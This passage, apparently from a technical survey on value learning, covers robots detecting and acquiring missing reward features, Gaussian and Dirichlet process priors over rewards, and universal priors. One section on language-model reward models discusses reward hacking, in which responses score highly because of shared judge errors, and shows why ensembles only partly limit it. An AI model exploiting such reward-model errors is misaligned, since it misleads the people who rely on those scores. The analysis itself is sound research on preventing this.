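For the first experiment, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to push a seven-jointed robot arm once while it carried a cup. Each push was meant to correct the arm's distance from the table, its distance from the person or the angle of the cup. The robot did not learn from the pushes as they happened. The researchers later ran the estimator on the recordings, varying which features the robot had. $\hat\beta$ was significantly higher when the robot had the feature that the push was meant to correct (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017). Pushes meant to correct a missing feature still changed the other features noticeably, which is why a standard learner learns the wrong thing from them.

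The second experiment had 12 participants from a university campus, ten with technical backgrounds, and the robot learned in real time. In two of the four tasks the arm carried a cup too high, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. The robot's model included the relevant feature in one task of each pair. The researchers showed participants the trajectory to aim for, and each participant used both the standard learner and the new one.

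The main measure was regret, the gap between the feature values of the desired trajectory and those of the actual one. The new learner had significantly lower regret when the relevant feature was missing (p = 0.001), and the two learners did equally well when it was present (p = 0.9991). With a missing feature, the new learner's weights also moved around less (p = 0.0025). In a questionnaire, participants reported less unintended learning with the new method, but their ratings of whether the robot completed the task or understood what they wanted did not differ significantly. The paper gives F(1,7) = 9.15 and p = 0.0046 for unintended learning, although those degrees of freedom would imply a p-value of about 0.02.

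Neither learner could represent the missing preference, so the new learner's regret was probably lower because it avoided damage. After the push in the opening example, the new robot does not sink towards the table, but it may come just as close to the person next time, and she would then have to push it again.

The 2020 paper applies the idea to full demonstrations, which leave time to calculate the joint posterior over a grid of 19 weight vectors and nine values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 100. Twelve people guided the robot's arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot had features for efficiency, distance to the table and distance to the laptop. When people tried to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations were each enough to give the robot high confidence in the correct weights. When they tried to keep the cup away from their bodies, for which the robot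 had no feature, its posterior favored the lowest values of $\beta$ under every hypothesis.

Low confidence can also be a false alarm. When the goal was to keep the cup close to the table, most people lowered it gradually, but the optimal path under the robot's feature dropped to table height at once. The robot therefore explained a single demonstration poorly even though it had the right feature, and it needed all twelve demonstrations to identify the correct weights. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people choose.

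They suggest that if the most probable $\beta$ is below a threshold for every hypothesis, the robot should either stop and ask for clarification or ignore the input. Ignoring it is sensible if the robot's existing plan is tolerable, but a push the robot can't explain may be urgent.

### Acquiring the missing feature

*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) adds a way for the robot to learn a missing feature. When $\hat\beta$ falls below the threshold, the robot asks the person for "feature traces", movements that start where the missing feature is strong and end where it is weak. To teach distance from a laptop, the person starts with the arm above the laptop and moves it away in several directions. A neural network learns a function whose value falls along each trace. One trace with 21 states gives 210 ordered pairs to learn from, so a few traces provide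 a lot of training data. The robot adds the new feature with a weight of zero and then learns its weight from the original push. The person supplies the content that the catch-all lacked, but has to know what is missing and be able to demonstrate it.

A language model can propose the feature instead. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called ALGAE, which shows a language model the person's trajectory next to the robot's best attempt and prompts it for a feature that would explain the difference. The model also writes code to compute that feature. The robot then relearns its weights, and the system repeats this process until the two trajectories are close enough. In the simulations, however, the program measured closeness using the true features, which a robot in someone's home would not have.

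The best-supported successor so far is FLEX, from *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026). The person types a correction such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" and a language model checks whether the current features cover it. If they don't, the model adds a new feature. It can also widen a feature, for example from laptops to all electronics, and remove features that seem irrelevant. The robot then learns the weights from demonstrations.

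The researchers tested FLEX against two alternatives in a simulated grid world. One was ALGAE, which starts with a long list of features and only removes some. The other was a single unstructured request to the language model. The robot scored 1 if it took the best trajectory by the true reward function and 0 if it took the worst.

| Method | Feature missing | Feature too narrow | Irrelevant feature | All three problems |
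|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLEX | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| ALGAE | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Removal only | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Single request | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.78 |

FLEX did no better than ALGAE when a feature was simply missing, and its advantage came from the other repairs. Twelve people who typed corrections to a simulated arm rated FLEX above ALGAE for task performance (p = 0.035) and for understanding their intentions (p = 0.006). All the methods in the simulations used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so a newer one might narrow some of these gaps.

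The researchers chose common-sense preferences for participants to teach, such as keeping coffee away from electronics or a lit candle away from tissues. They report that FLEX breaks down for personal or counterintuitive preferences. That is a serious weakness here, because designers are likely to have thought of the common preferences already. Removing features can also recreate the original problem, because a feature that the language model wrongly discards has no weight until a later correction brings it back.

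In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) point out that a feature can vary widely across demonstrations either because the person doesn't care about it or because they weren't paying attention to it. In their model, the probability of a demonstration depends only on the product of care and attention, so demonstrations alone can't separate the two. Their robot picks out features with suspiciously high variance and tells the person which one it is unsure about. In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, naming the feature before asking for more demonstrations raised the learned reward's score by 0.021 on average. Asking without an explanation lowered it by 0.018, and first showing the robot's current behavior lowered it by 0.016.

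These are small changes on a scale from 0 to 1, and the explanation always named the right feature, so the study tested the question but not the detection. The method also assumes that the feature is already on a list of candidates. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) makes the same assumption and uses the same kind of detection to choose which pairs of behaviors the person should compare. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026), people can teach a feature that isn't on the list by moving an object while the robot's motion stays the same. The robot can identify what the correction is about because only the object has changed.

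### When a wrong hypothesis fits

In one of the demonstration experiments, people again tried to keep the cup away from their bodies, but started from a different position. Some of their movements also happened to stay clear of the laptop, and from one such demonstration the robot became highly confident that the person cared about the laptop. Other movements took a short path past the laptop, and when the robot used all twelve demonstrations, its confidence was low again. Bobu and colleagues conclude that a robot needs varied data to detect a missing feature. If one room layout in ten separates two features, a robot needs 22 random layouts for a 90% chance of seeing at least one that separates them.

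The laundry robot would fail the same way if it estimated $\beta$ for each of its candidates after the twenty evenings. "Rug" gives the hallway and the kitchen the same top value, so every choice the person made was optimal under "rug". The likelihood of "rug" therefore keeps rising with $\beta$, towards 3.7 times its value at $\beta = 1$, while the other two candidates fit best at $\beta = 0$. The robot ends up with the greatest possible confidence in the wrong function. Checking the overall likelihood doesn't help either, because at $\beta = 1$ the actual total log loss under "rug" is 15.2 (in natural logarithms), which is lower than the expected 17.7.

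A more specific test, one that checks how the person breaks ties, would reveal the problem, but the designer would have to think of it. If the person were indifferent between the two routes, a split at least as uneven as 17 to 3 would have a probability of about 0.3%.

No test can distinguish a wrong utility function from the true one if both give every observation the same probability. The test would raise the alarm equally often for both, so a test with a 5% false alarm rate would have only a 5% chance of catching the wrong function. The candidate that is wrong only about the nursery wall can't be distinguished from the true function while the robot sees only laundry. The methods for acquiring features don't help either, because they rely on an unexplained push, a difference between trajectories or a complaint, and the first complaint might come after the robot has knocked down the wall.

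Adding hypotheses can weaken the test. Bobu and colleagues point out that in a more expressive hypothesis space, some hypothesis may explain almost any single input, and the robot can mistake a missing feature for slight noise. Enlarging the space to make room for the true function therefore also makes it harder to notice if that function is still missing.

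## Gaussian process and Dirichlet process priors over rewards

The robots described so far acquire missing features one at a time, whereas nonparametric priors enlarge the hypothesis space in advance. A Gaussian process prior lets the reward be almost any function of the features, and a Dirichlet process prior lets the people who provide the data have any number of different reward functions. Researchers have built working learners that use each prior, mostly for small simulated worlds.

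### A Gaussian process over rewards

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, under which the function's values at any finite set of points have a joint normal distribution. For a value learner, each point is a situation described by a list of numbers (its inputs), and the function gives the reward. The designer chooses a mean, usually zero everywhere, and a kernel $k(x,x')$, which is the covariance between the rewards at $x$ and $x'$. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel:

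$$k(x,x') = \sigma^2 \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

This kernel gives similar inputs similar rewards, and the length-scale $\ell$ determines how quickly the similarity fades. Take a variance $\sigma^2$ of 1, and suppose the learner knows that the reward at one point is 1. At any other point, the predicted reward then has mean $k$ and variance $1-k^2$:

| Distance in length-scales | Predicted mean | Variance |
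|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.607 | 0.632 |
| 2 | 0.135 | 0.982 |
| 3 | 0.011 | 0.9999 |

Three length-scales away, the learner is almost back to its prior, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

### Learning from choices

*Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2011) uses the noisily rational model for sequences of actions to learn rewards from choices. The probability that a person takes action $a$ in state $s$ is proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$, where $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward they can expect after taking it. The learner treats the rewards at a selected set of points as unknown numbers and uses the kernel to interpolate between them. It searches for the rewards and kernel settings that maximize the probability of the demonstrations multiplied by the prior. Each input has its own length-scale, so an irrelevant input can end up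 with a very long one.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process* (Qiao and Beling, 2012) uses a separate Gaussian process for each action and records each observation as a set of preferences for the chosen action over the others. The probability of a preference for $a$ over $b$ is $\Phi\big((Q(s,a)-Q(s,b))/(\sqrt{2}\,\sigma)\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\sigma$ is the size of the noise. If $a$ is better by 1 and $\sigma = 1$, the probability is 76%. This likelihood makes finding the most probable rewards a convex problem, so the search can't get stuck at a local optimum that isn't the best overall. In one simulation, a car too weak to climb straight out of a valley had to build up speed by reversing up the opposite slope. The data included the expert's action in only half of the states, but the learned policy performed about as well as the expert's.

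Levine and colleagues tested their method on a grid of 32 by 32 cells with colored objects. The reward was positive within 3 cells of one color and 2 cells of another, negative near the first color alone, and zero elsewhere. No weighted sum of distances can reproduce that pattern. With 16 or more demonstrations of eight steps each, the method consistently learned rewards that led to behavior as good as the true rewards would produce, and the learned rewards also worked well on new arrangements of objects. It also learned from people driving in a simulator to go fast except near police vehicles. Levine and colleagues acknowledge choosing tasks that are hard for linear methods, and expect those methods to do about as well when somebody already knows good features.

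Computing time grows with the cube of the number of points at which the learner represents the reward. Using 100 points instead of all 1,024 cells makes the slowest step about 1,000 times faster. Levine and colleagues also treat the interpolation as exact while fitting, and their learner produces a single best reward function instead of a full posterior.

### The functions that the prior covers

A Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel gives every individual function probability zero. But on any closed and bounded range of inputs, the prior's support contains every continuous function, if the distance between two functions is the largest gap between them. This is because sums of smooth bumps can approximate any continuous function arbitrarily closely, and the process gives positive probability to every neighborhood of each such sum. Some other kernels cover less, such as the linear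 kernel, which produces only straight lines and planes.

The police rule shows why the choice of distance matters. Suppose the true reward jumps from 0 to −10 when a speeding driver comes within two car-lengths of a police vehicle. Any continuous function must be off by at least 5 somewhere near the jump, so the true function isn't in the support if distance is the largest gap between two functions. It is in the support if distance is the average gap, because a continuous function can drop as steeply as necessary. Levine and colleagues offer a modified kernel for such rewards that lets the function change quickly in one region and slowly in others.

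A reward function can also be in the prior's support and still have very little prior probability near it. Suppose the true reward is 1 at each of ten points that are many length-scales apart. A random draw from the prior has a 4.8% chance of coming within 0.1 of the true reward at a given point, and about a 7 in 100 trillion chance of doing so at all ten. A learner can overcome such a small prior with evidence from all ten points, but it has no evidence about points where nobody has made a choice.

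### Unfamiliar plans and the prior mean

In unfamiliar situations, the learner's variance is large, which correctly reflects that it knows almost nothing about them. But a learner that maximizes expected reward doesn't use the variance. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the policy with the lowest expected loss is the best policy for the mean reward function. This is because the value of a fixed policy is a sum of the states' rewards, each weighted by how often the policy visits that state, with later visits discounted. The value is therefore linear in the rewards, so its expectation depends only on their means.

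The zero prior mean affects how the robot ranks unfamiliar plans against familiar ones. Suppose the laundry robot's three routes are many length-scales apart in its input space, and it has seen enough choices to know that the hallway is worth 2 more than the rug route and the kitchen 2 more than the hallway. Adding the same constant to every reward would not change anyone's choices, so the data can't determine the overall level. The prior determines it instead, and the posterior means are −2 for the rug route, 0 for the hallway and 2 for the kitchen. Knocking down the nursery wall is unlike anything the robot has observed, so its mean reward is also about 0, and the robot ranks it level with the hallway and above the rug route.

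People mostly choose among acceptable options, so a typical unfamiliar plan may be much worse than an average familiar one. A designer could give unfamiliar inputs a lower prior mean, which amounts to assuming that the status quo is tolerable.

Levine and colleagues suggest using the variance to learn a "conservative" policy that avoids uncertain regions, or to tell the expert where more demonstrations would help, but leave both to future work. In the laundry example, the first suggestion helps only in part. The overall level is still uncertain, so each familiar route has a standard deviation of 0.58, against 1 for the wall. If the robot scores each option by its mean minus one standard deviation, the kitchen gets 1.42, the hallway −0.58, the wall −1.00 and the rug route −2.58. The robot would no longer rank knocking down the wall level with taking the hallway, but it would still prefer it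 to stepping on the rug. Subtracting three standard deviations gives −3.00 for the wall and −3.73 for the rug route, and their order changes only when the robot subtracts more than about 4.7.

### A Dirichlet process over types of people

Demonstrations often come from several people who want different things. A learner that fits one reward function to all of them gets an average that may suit nobody. Choi and Kim (2012), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, use a Dirichlet process instead. Its draws are discrete distributions, so different demonstrations can share exactly the same reward function, and the number of distinct reward functions has no fixed limit. In their model, the data arise in three steps:

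$$G \sim \mathrm{DP}(\alpha, G_0), \qquad r_m \sim G, \qquad X_m \sim P(X \mid r_m)$$

$G_0$ is an ordinary prior over reward functions, such as independent normal distributions for the feature weights, and $G$ is the unknown distribution of reward functions in the population. Each demonstration $X_m$ comes from someone with reward function $r_m$ whose choices are noisily rational.

Computing the posterior exactly would require summing over every way of grouping the demonstrations, so Choi and Kim sample from it. The sampler takes out one demonstration at a time and proposes a type for it. It proposes an existing type with probability proportional to the number of other demonstrations of that type, and a new type with probability proportional to the concentration $\alpha$. If the type is new, the sampler draws a reward function for it from $G_0$. It accepts the proposal if the demonstration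 is at least as probable under the proposed reward function as under the current one. Otherwise, it accepts with probability equal to the ratio of the proposed probability to the current one. After going through all the demonstrations, the sampler makes a small random change to each type's reward function, biased towards higher posterior probability, and accepts or rejects it by a similar rule. It repeats this cycle many times.

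With $\alpha = 5$ and 20 demonstrations, the probability of proposing a new type is $5/(5+19) = 5/24$, or about 21%. The new type serves as a catch-all hypothesis with a definite prior and the likelihood that Barnard asked for, which is the average probability of the demonstration over reward functions drawn from $G_0$. Suppose the learner has sorted 20 people into two types of ten and then watches a 21st. The prior probability of a new type is now 5/25, or 20%. If the newcomer's behavior has probability 0.001 under each existing type and 0.01 on average under $G_0$, the posterior probability of a new type is 71%. The learner can also infer what the new type is like from this behavior, so nobody has to propose the new reward function.

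Before the newcomer does anything, though, the new type has little influence on decisions. If $G_0$ centers every weight on zero, the average reward of every option under the new type is zero, as with the symmetric catch-all. If half of the earlier people love red objects and hate blue ones, and the other half do the reverse, their rewards also cancel out on average. So an expected-reward maximizer facing someone it has never observed uses the kind of average the model was meant to avoid.

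The size of the catch-all depends on the amount of data and on $\alpha$, which the designer chooses. At $\alpha = 5$, the expected number of types among 20 demonstrations is about 8.5. After 1,000 demonstrations, the probability that the next one starts a new type is 0.5%. This decline is reasonable if the learner has sampled people at random, but less so if its next customer comes from a different country.

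Choi and Kim tested their method on three simulated drivers with different styles, using three demonstrations from each. With a normal prior, the method found 3.1 types on average, and the policies it learned fell short of the best ones by 0.36. Fitting each demonstration separately gave a shortfall of 0.52. An earlier clustering method, which was given the correct maximum of three types, had a shortfall of 4.53 because it often settled on a bad grouping. In the video game *Mario Bros*, Choi and Kim's method sorted 12 games by four players into five types. It split the games of one player, who liked to kill enemies, between two types, and grouped one game by the player who collected coins with the expert player's games.

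*Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses a similar mixture to divide the observations into smaller groups, so that a simpler reward function can explain each one. The number of types a learner finds may differ from the number of people, since one person may behave differently in different situations.

### A recent implementation

In *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026) built an open-source version of Choi and Kim's approach. They tested it on a 10 by 10 grid, where 16 yes-or-no features describe the colors of the nearest and second-nearest objects. Ten demonstrations came from simulated experts who liked red and disliked blue, and ten from experts with the opposite tastes. Each demonstration had 20 steps. The true rewards were weighted sums of the same 16 features the learner used, so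 the hypothesis space contained the true rewards.

After 500 cycles, which took 134 seconds, the sampler had found two types and sorted all 20 demonstrations correctly, for an adjusted Rand index of 1.000. On this index, 1 is a perfect grouping and 0 is the expected score for a random one. A standard method that fits a single reward function puts every demonstration in one group, so it scores 0 by construction and is an uninformative baseline here.

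The result is sensitive to settings. In a separate test with 300 cycles and a single random seed, the sampler never found the correct grouping:

| Concentration $\alpha$ | Types found (truth: 2) | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 or 5 | 3 | 0.458 |
| 7 | 4 | 0.667 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.547 |

Katupilla and Lakshminath say that the sampler needs more than 300 cycles to escape from an intermediate grouping, but they also report that their main run, with $\alpha = 5$, reached two types within about 250 cycles. Splitting the work among eight processors made the sampler 4.8 times as fast, but the index fell to 0.140 because the processors' copies of a type differed slightly and the program counted them as separate types.

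With a third type of expert, who liked black objects, the index was between 0.48 and 0.58. The paper claims that the sampler identified three types in all runs, which is hard to reconcile with its account of the second grid, where the sampler found three types only between cycles 150 and 250 and then repeatedly merged two of them. Katupilla and Lakshminath attribute the poor sorting to too much overlap between the experts' paths, and changing $\alpha$ didn't help.

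Correct sorting also doesn't guarantee correct rewards. The default grid contains no blue objects, so experts who liked blue could only avoid red. If the two-type test used this grid, as seems likely, the demonstrations gave no direct information about how much anyone liked blue. The paper reports an average distance of 1.355 between the true and recovered weights after normalization. If both sets of weights have length 1, as the paper's definition suggests, this corresponds to an angle of about 85 degrees, so the recovered weights were almost unrelated to the true ones. Some of the error may be harmless, because adding the same amount to the weights of all the nearest-object colors doesn't affect behavior. But if a blue object appeared, the learned rewards might not reflect that half of the experts would want it.

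Running a sampler for longer helps if it would otherwise stop too early, but guarantees about how long is enough are limited. Ramachandran and Amir prove fast convergence for a single reward function with a uniform prior, if the rewards are small enough relative to the number of states. In *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011) bound the error from sampling a limited number of policies when the set of possible reward functions is finite. With rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.95 and 10,000 samples, the expected error in value is at most 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 20. They note that their theorem doesn't directly apply to infinite sets of reward functions.

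### Convergence with more data

Even with exact computation, whether the posterior converges to the truth depends on the prior and on what the learner observes. Schwartz's theorem, mentioned earlier, requires the truth to be in the prior's Kullback-Leibler support. For stronger forms of convergence, it also requires a statistical test that can reliably distinguish the truth from distant hypotheses.

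A Gaussian process prior can meet the support condition. Suppose people make one-off choices from a finite list of options, and a candidate reward is always within $\varepsilon$ of the true reward. Under the noisily rational model, the log probability of any choice under the candidate is then within $2\beta\varepsilon$ of its true value, so the Kullback-Leibler divergence is also at most $2\beta\varepsilon$. If the true reward is continuous, the prior gives positive probability to candidates within any $\varepsilon > 0$ of it, and therefore to every Kullback-Leibler neighborhood of the truth. With enough independent choices, the posterior will converge to the right choice probabilities if the model of how people choose is correct.

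This guarantee covers only situations in which people actually choose, so it doesn't extend to the nursery wall. Covering all situations quickly becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. If each input spans ten length-scales, dividing the input space into cells one length-scale wide gives ten cells for one input and a million for six. The learner can cover fewer cells if it learns that some inputs don't matter.

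Persi Diaconis and David Freedman showed in 1986 that a Bayesian estimate may never converge to the right value, even in a simple-looking problem. A statistician estimates a quantity from repeated measurements with symmetric errors, using a Dirichlet process as a prior for the unknown error distribution. This can happen even though the prior's support, in the usual sense for distributions, includes the true error distribution.

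A thermostat example with made-up numbers shows how this can happen. The owner likes a room at 20 degrees but overcorrects, setting the thermostat very close to 22 when cold and very close to 18 when hot, equally often. The thermostat assumes that the settings scatter symmetrically around the preferred temperature. Its prior for the errors is a symmetric version of the Dirichlet process, centered on a standard Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails. Because the settings never repeat exactly, the Dirichlet process gives them the same relative likelihoods as if the errors followed the Cauchy distribution. The thermostat is therefore fitting a Cauchy curve, although its prior seems to allow any symmetric distribution.

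That curve fits best close to one of the two clusters, at about 18.3 or 21.7, rather than at 20. Each additional setting near 22 multiplies the odds of 21.7 against 18.3 by about 14, and each setting near 18 divides them by 14. As in the earlier fair-coin example with two wrong hypotheses, the thermostat will keep switching between two wrong temperatures and will usually be very confident in one of them. Here the learner is flexible about how people err, not about what they want, but that flexibility still ruins its estimate of what they want, so a more flexible planner is not necessarily safer.

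Priors can be designed to avoid this. Replacing the discrete draws with smooth mixtures often restores convergence, because the prior can then come close to a smooth error distribution in the Kullback-Leibler sense. In an infinite-dimensional space, each combination of prior and likelihood needs its own check for convergence.

### The inputs stay fixed

Qiao and Beling write that their method "makes no assumptions about the form of the reward function". That is fair as a description of the function's shape, but the reward still depends only on features that somebody has chosen. If two situations have the same features, the squared-exponential kernel gives their rewards a correlation of 1, so every function in the prior gives them the same reward.

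Suppose the laundry robot's only input is whether a route crosses the rug. The hallway and the kitchen then have the same input, although their true values are 2 and 4. Every function under the prior gives them the same value, so it must be wrong by at least 1 about one of them. The true function is therefore outside the prior's support, and no amount of data can change that. A Dirichlet process has the same limitation. If the shopping assistant's inputs are price and taste, it can discover any number of customer types who weigh price and taste differently, but it can't discover a type who avoids nuts.

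The problem is harder to notice when the situations happen to differ in the available inputs. Suppose the robot also measures walking time. The kitchen route is the longest, so a flexible function can explain the person's choices as a liking for longer walks on bare floor. This function predicts the choices on laundry evenings very well, so a test of fit would not reveal the problem. If a slightly longer route past the child's door then becomes available, the robot may well prefer it.

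The variance doesn't help here either, because the kernel measures only how far apart the inputs are. A plan that resembles a familiar route in walking time and rug contact has low variance, even if it also involves knocking down the nursery wall. The conservative policy that Levine and colleagues propose would therefore treat the plan's estimated reward as reliable.

Jin, Damianou and colleagues (2015), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process*, call the reliance on predefined features a bottleneck. Their method stacks Gaussian processes, so that one layer computes new features from the given ones and the next computes the reward from the new features. Choi and Kim, in *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build new features as logical combinations of given ones, such as "near a police car and in the left lane". Both methods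 can find useful combinations that nobody listed, but they can't recover a distinction that is missing from the original inputs. To learn such a distinction, a robot needs new measurements or a person who points out what is missing, as in the feature-learning methods described earlier.

Giving the learner raw camera images and sound would remove many of these omissions, but a simple kernel on raw pixels would treat the same room as unfamiliar whenever the light changed. To generalize sensibly, the learner needs a measure of similarity that reflects what people care about, which is part of what it was supposed to learn.

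### Shared errors in reward models for language models

With language models, the inputs are very rich and the similarity measure comes from earlier training. Developers train a reward model, often a modified language model, to score responses the way people would, then use it to select responses or train another model. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes several attempts to add Bayesian uncertainty to reward models. One places an approximate normal distribution around some of the trained weights and uses the resulting uncertainty to limit over-optimization, in which a response scores highly because of the reward model's errors. Another common approach trains an ensemble of models and treats their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty.

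These methods protect against an error only if plausible reward models disagree about it. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested this for language models that judge answers. Two judges were trained from the same base model, Qwen-2.5-7B, and differed only in their random seed. Their errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, depending on the prompt wording, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Adding the second judge to the panel was worth only 0.11 of an independent judge. On a standard set of comparisons, the panel's majority verdict was wrong on 319 items, and removing one group of judges with correlated errors corrected 150 of them.

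Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show how such correlations limit an ensemble. If $J$ judges have errors with variance $\sigma^2$ and average correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right).$$

Ten judges reduce the variance to a tenth if their errors are independent, but only to 0.32 if $\rho = 0.24$. In that case, no number of judges can bring it below 0.24.

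The error left after averaging matters more when the ensemble is used to search for the highest score. Afrin and Shihab prove that if the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, picking the best-scoring of $K$ responses loses at most $2\sqrt{2v\ln K}$ in expected true quality, where $v$ is the variance of the average error. For 100 responses and $\sigma = 1$, the bound is 6.1 for a single judge and 1.9 for ten independent ones. If judges' scores were as correlated as the verdicts of different models in the experiment, the bound would be 3.4 for ten judges and 3.0 for an unlimited number. Averaging is still worthwhile, but most of the benefit comes from the first few judges. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) also proves that ensembles reduce reward hacking.

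We can't detect the error that judges share from their disagreement. If we add any function $h$ that averages zero over the possible responses to the true quality, and subtract it from every judge's error, the scores stay the same, and so does the disagreement. Afrin and Shihab conclude that we can't determine the size of the shared error from the scores alone. For instance, a panel that overrates confident-sounding answers gives the same scores as an accurate panel would if sounding confident made answers better.

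Afrin and Shihab also cite Eisenstein and colleagues, who found that ensembles help more if their members already differ before reward-model training. This fits the comparison with fixed inputs, because models with the same origin start with the same internal features. But some errors remained even in the more varied ensembles, so different base models are only a partial remedy.

Detecting a shared error requires outside information about quality. One stronger judge isn't enough, because random noise in its scores looks exactly like an error shared by the whole panel. Afrin and Shihab prove that two outside measures can distinguish noise from shared error if their errors are independent of each other and of the panel's. They recommend combining different kinds of measure, such as an exact checker and a separate judge. Exact checkers exist for arithmetic and some code, but for what people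 value, the outside measure would usually be more human judgment, which may share the errors of the judgments that trained the panel.

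## A universal prior over computable reward functions

A universal prior treats every computer program as a hypothesis, so it does not depend on hand-picked inputs. A program can read the whole recording of what a robot has seen and heard and compute any relevant feature, such as whether a child is asleep behind a door.

### Weighting reward functions by program length

Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior of this kind in 1964 for predicting sequences of symbols. To adapt the idea to rewards, a designer picks a programming language in which every program finishes with an end marker, so that no program is the beginning of a longer one. Each program reads the record of a situation and returns a reward, to whatever accuracy the learner asks for. The designer then gives every computable reward function $R$ the weight

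$$w(R) = 2^{-K(R)},$$

where $K(R)$, the Kolmogorov complexity of $R$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. The end marker keeps the total weight from exceeding 1. If someone writes a program by tossing a coin for each bit, a given program of length $\ell$ comes up with probability $2^{-\ell}$. No run of tosses can produce two different programs, so these probabilities can't add up to more than 1.

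A function with a 20-bit program gets a weight of about one in a million, and one with a 1,000-bit program gets about $10^{-301}$. Even the second weight is positive, so if that function is the true one and the model of how people choose is correct, the learner's total extra log loss is at most 1,000 bits.

The prior gives positive weight to a wide range of reward functions. These include one that values quiet at exactly 0.3 and one that values it at $\pi/10$, because a program can compute as many digits of $\pi/10$ as needed. A program can also express the police rule's sudden drop, which caused trouble for the Gaussian process, with one "if" statement.

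Most reward functions still have prior probability zero, because there are uncountably many reward functions and only countably many programs. If coin tosses determined the infinitely many binary digits of the value of quiet, then with probability one no program would compute that value. This omission is harmless in practice, since some program matches the value to fifty decimal places. A more serious omission is the reward function of a mathematician who wants every conjecture she publishes to be true. No program can decide which conjectures are true, so no program computes her reward function.

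The programs' input also matters. De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, calls it philosophically questionable to define utility on an agent's perceptions, because people care about their family and friends, not just their perceptions of them. A program that reads only the robot's recordings can't directly reward a child's sleep after the robot has left the corridor. Each hypothesis would also need a model of the world to do that.

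Proposals of this kind usually start from *Learning What to Value*, which describes a "pool" of possible utility functions but doesn't require a universal prior over them. LessWrong's wiki article *Value learning* compares the value-learning agent to AIXI and describes it as considering "all possible utility functions". No prior can give each of those positive probability, and the computable ones are the natural substitute. However, most of the mathematics concerns AIXI itself, which is uncertain about its environment but has one fixed utility function, even in Wyeth and Hutter's version. The results therefore have to be adapted before they apply to a value learner, and some become weaker when adapted.

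### No computable learner covers them all

*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) simplifies and extends Hilary Putnam's 1963 argument against universal methods of induction. Suppose a robot runs a program that predicts which of two options a person will choose next. The person enjoys surprising the robot and always takes the option to which the program assigns the lower probability, or the first option if there is a tie. This behavior is computable, because one can run the robot's program and do the opposite. The robot incurs at least one bit of log loss on every choice, so its total loss grows without bound. If its prior had given this person a positive weight $w$, the total could never have exceeded $\log_2(1/w)$, so the weight must have been zero.

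The robot's problem remains when the person's choices are noisy. If the person values a surprise at 1 and chooses with $\beta = 1$, they take the less expected option 73% of the time, and the robot loses at least 0.16 bits per choice on average compared with someone who knows the truth.

The designer faces the same obstacle when writing the list of hypotheses. Suppose a program lists reward functions $R_1, R_2, \dots$ that give each situation either 0 or 1. The function that gives situation number $i$ the reward $1 - R_i(i)$ is computable, but it differs from every function on the list. Any computable list must therefore leave out some computable reward functions or include programs that never return an answer for some situations.

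Solomonoff and Leonid Levin took the second course and admitted every program. With the faulty programs included, a computer can approximate the mixture's probability for any sequence from below, with an estimate that never falls. But a prediction is the ratio of two such probabilities, and the estimate of a ratio can move in either direction. Sterkenburg proves that the predictions can't be approximated from below. If they could, one could show the predictor 1s until its estimated probability of another 1 passed 1/2, then show it a 0, and repeat this forever. The resulting sequence would be computable, so a universal predictor would have to learn it, but this predictor never would.

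The predictions are only "limit computable", which means that a program's answers eventually settle, but nobody can tell when they have. Giving the predictor the answers to uncomputable questions doesn't help, because the argument then applies to everything computable with those answers. Sterkenburg concludes that no prediction method can be universal.

A universal learner also lies outside its own hypothesis class. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) point out in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that AIXI is harder to compute than any environment it considers, so a history that includes its own actions need not fit any of its hypotheses. They also draw on an older theorem showing that a prior over entire sequences can fail to learn that every second bit repeats the one before it, if the other bits come from certain uncomputable sources. A value learner can avoid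 this particular failure by applying its prior to people's choices given the situations they face. The bound on log loss then holds however the situations arise.

### The choice of language

Program length depends on the programming language. If a 500-bit program written in language A can run any program written in language B, then no reward function's complexity in A exceeds its complexity in B by more than 500 bits. This is the invariance theorem. It means that changing the language adds at most a constant to the log loss, but a 500-bit difference changes a weight by a factor of $2^{500}$, or about $3 \times 10^{150}$.

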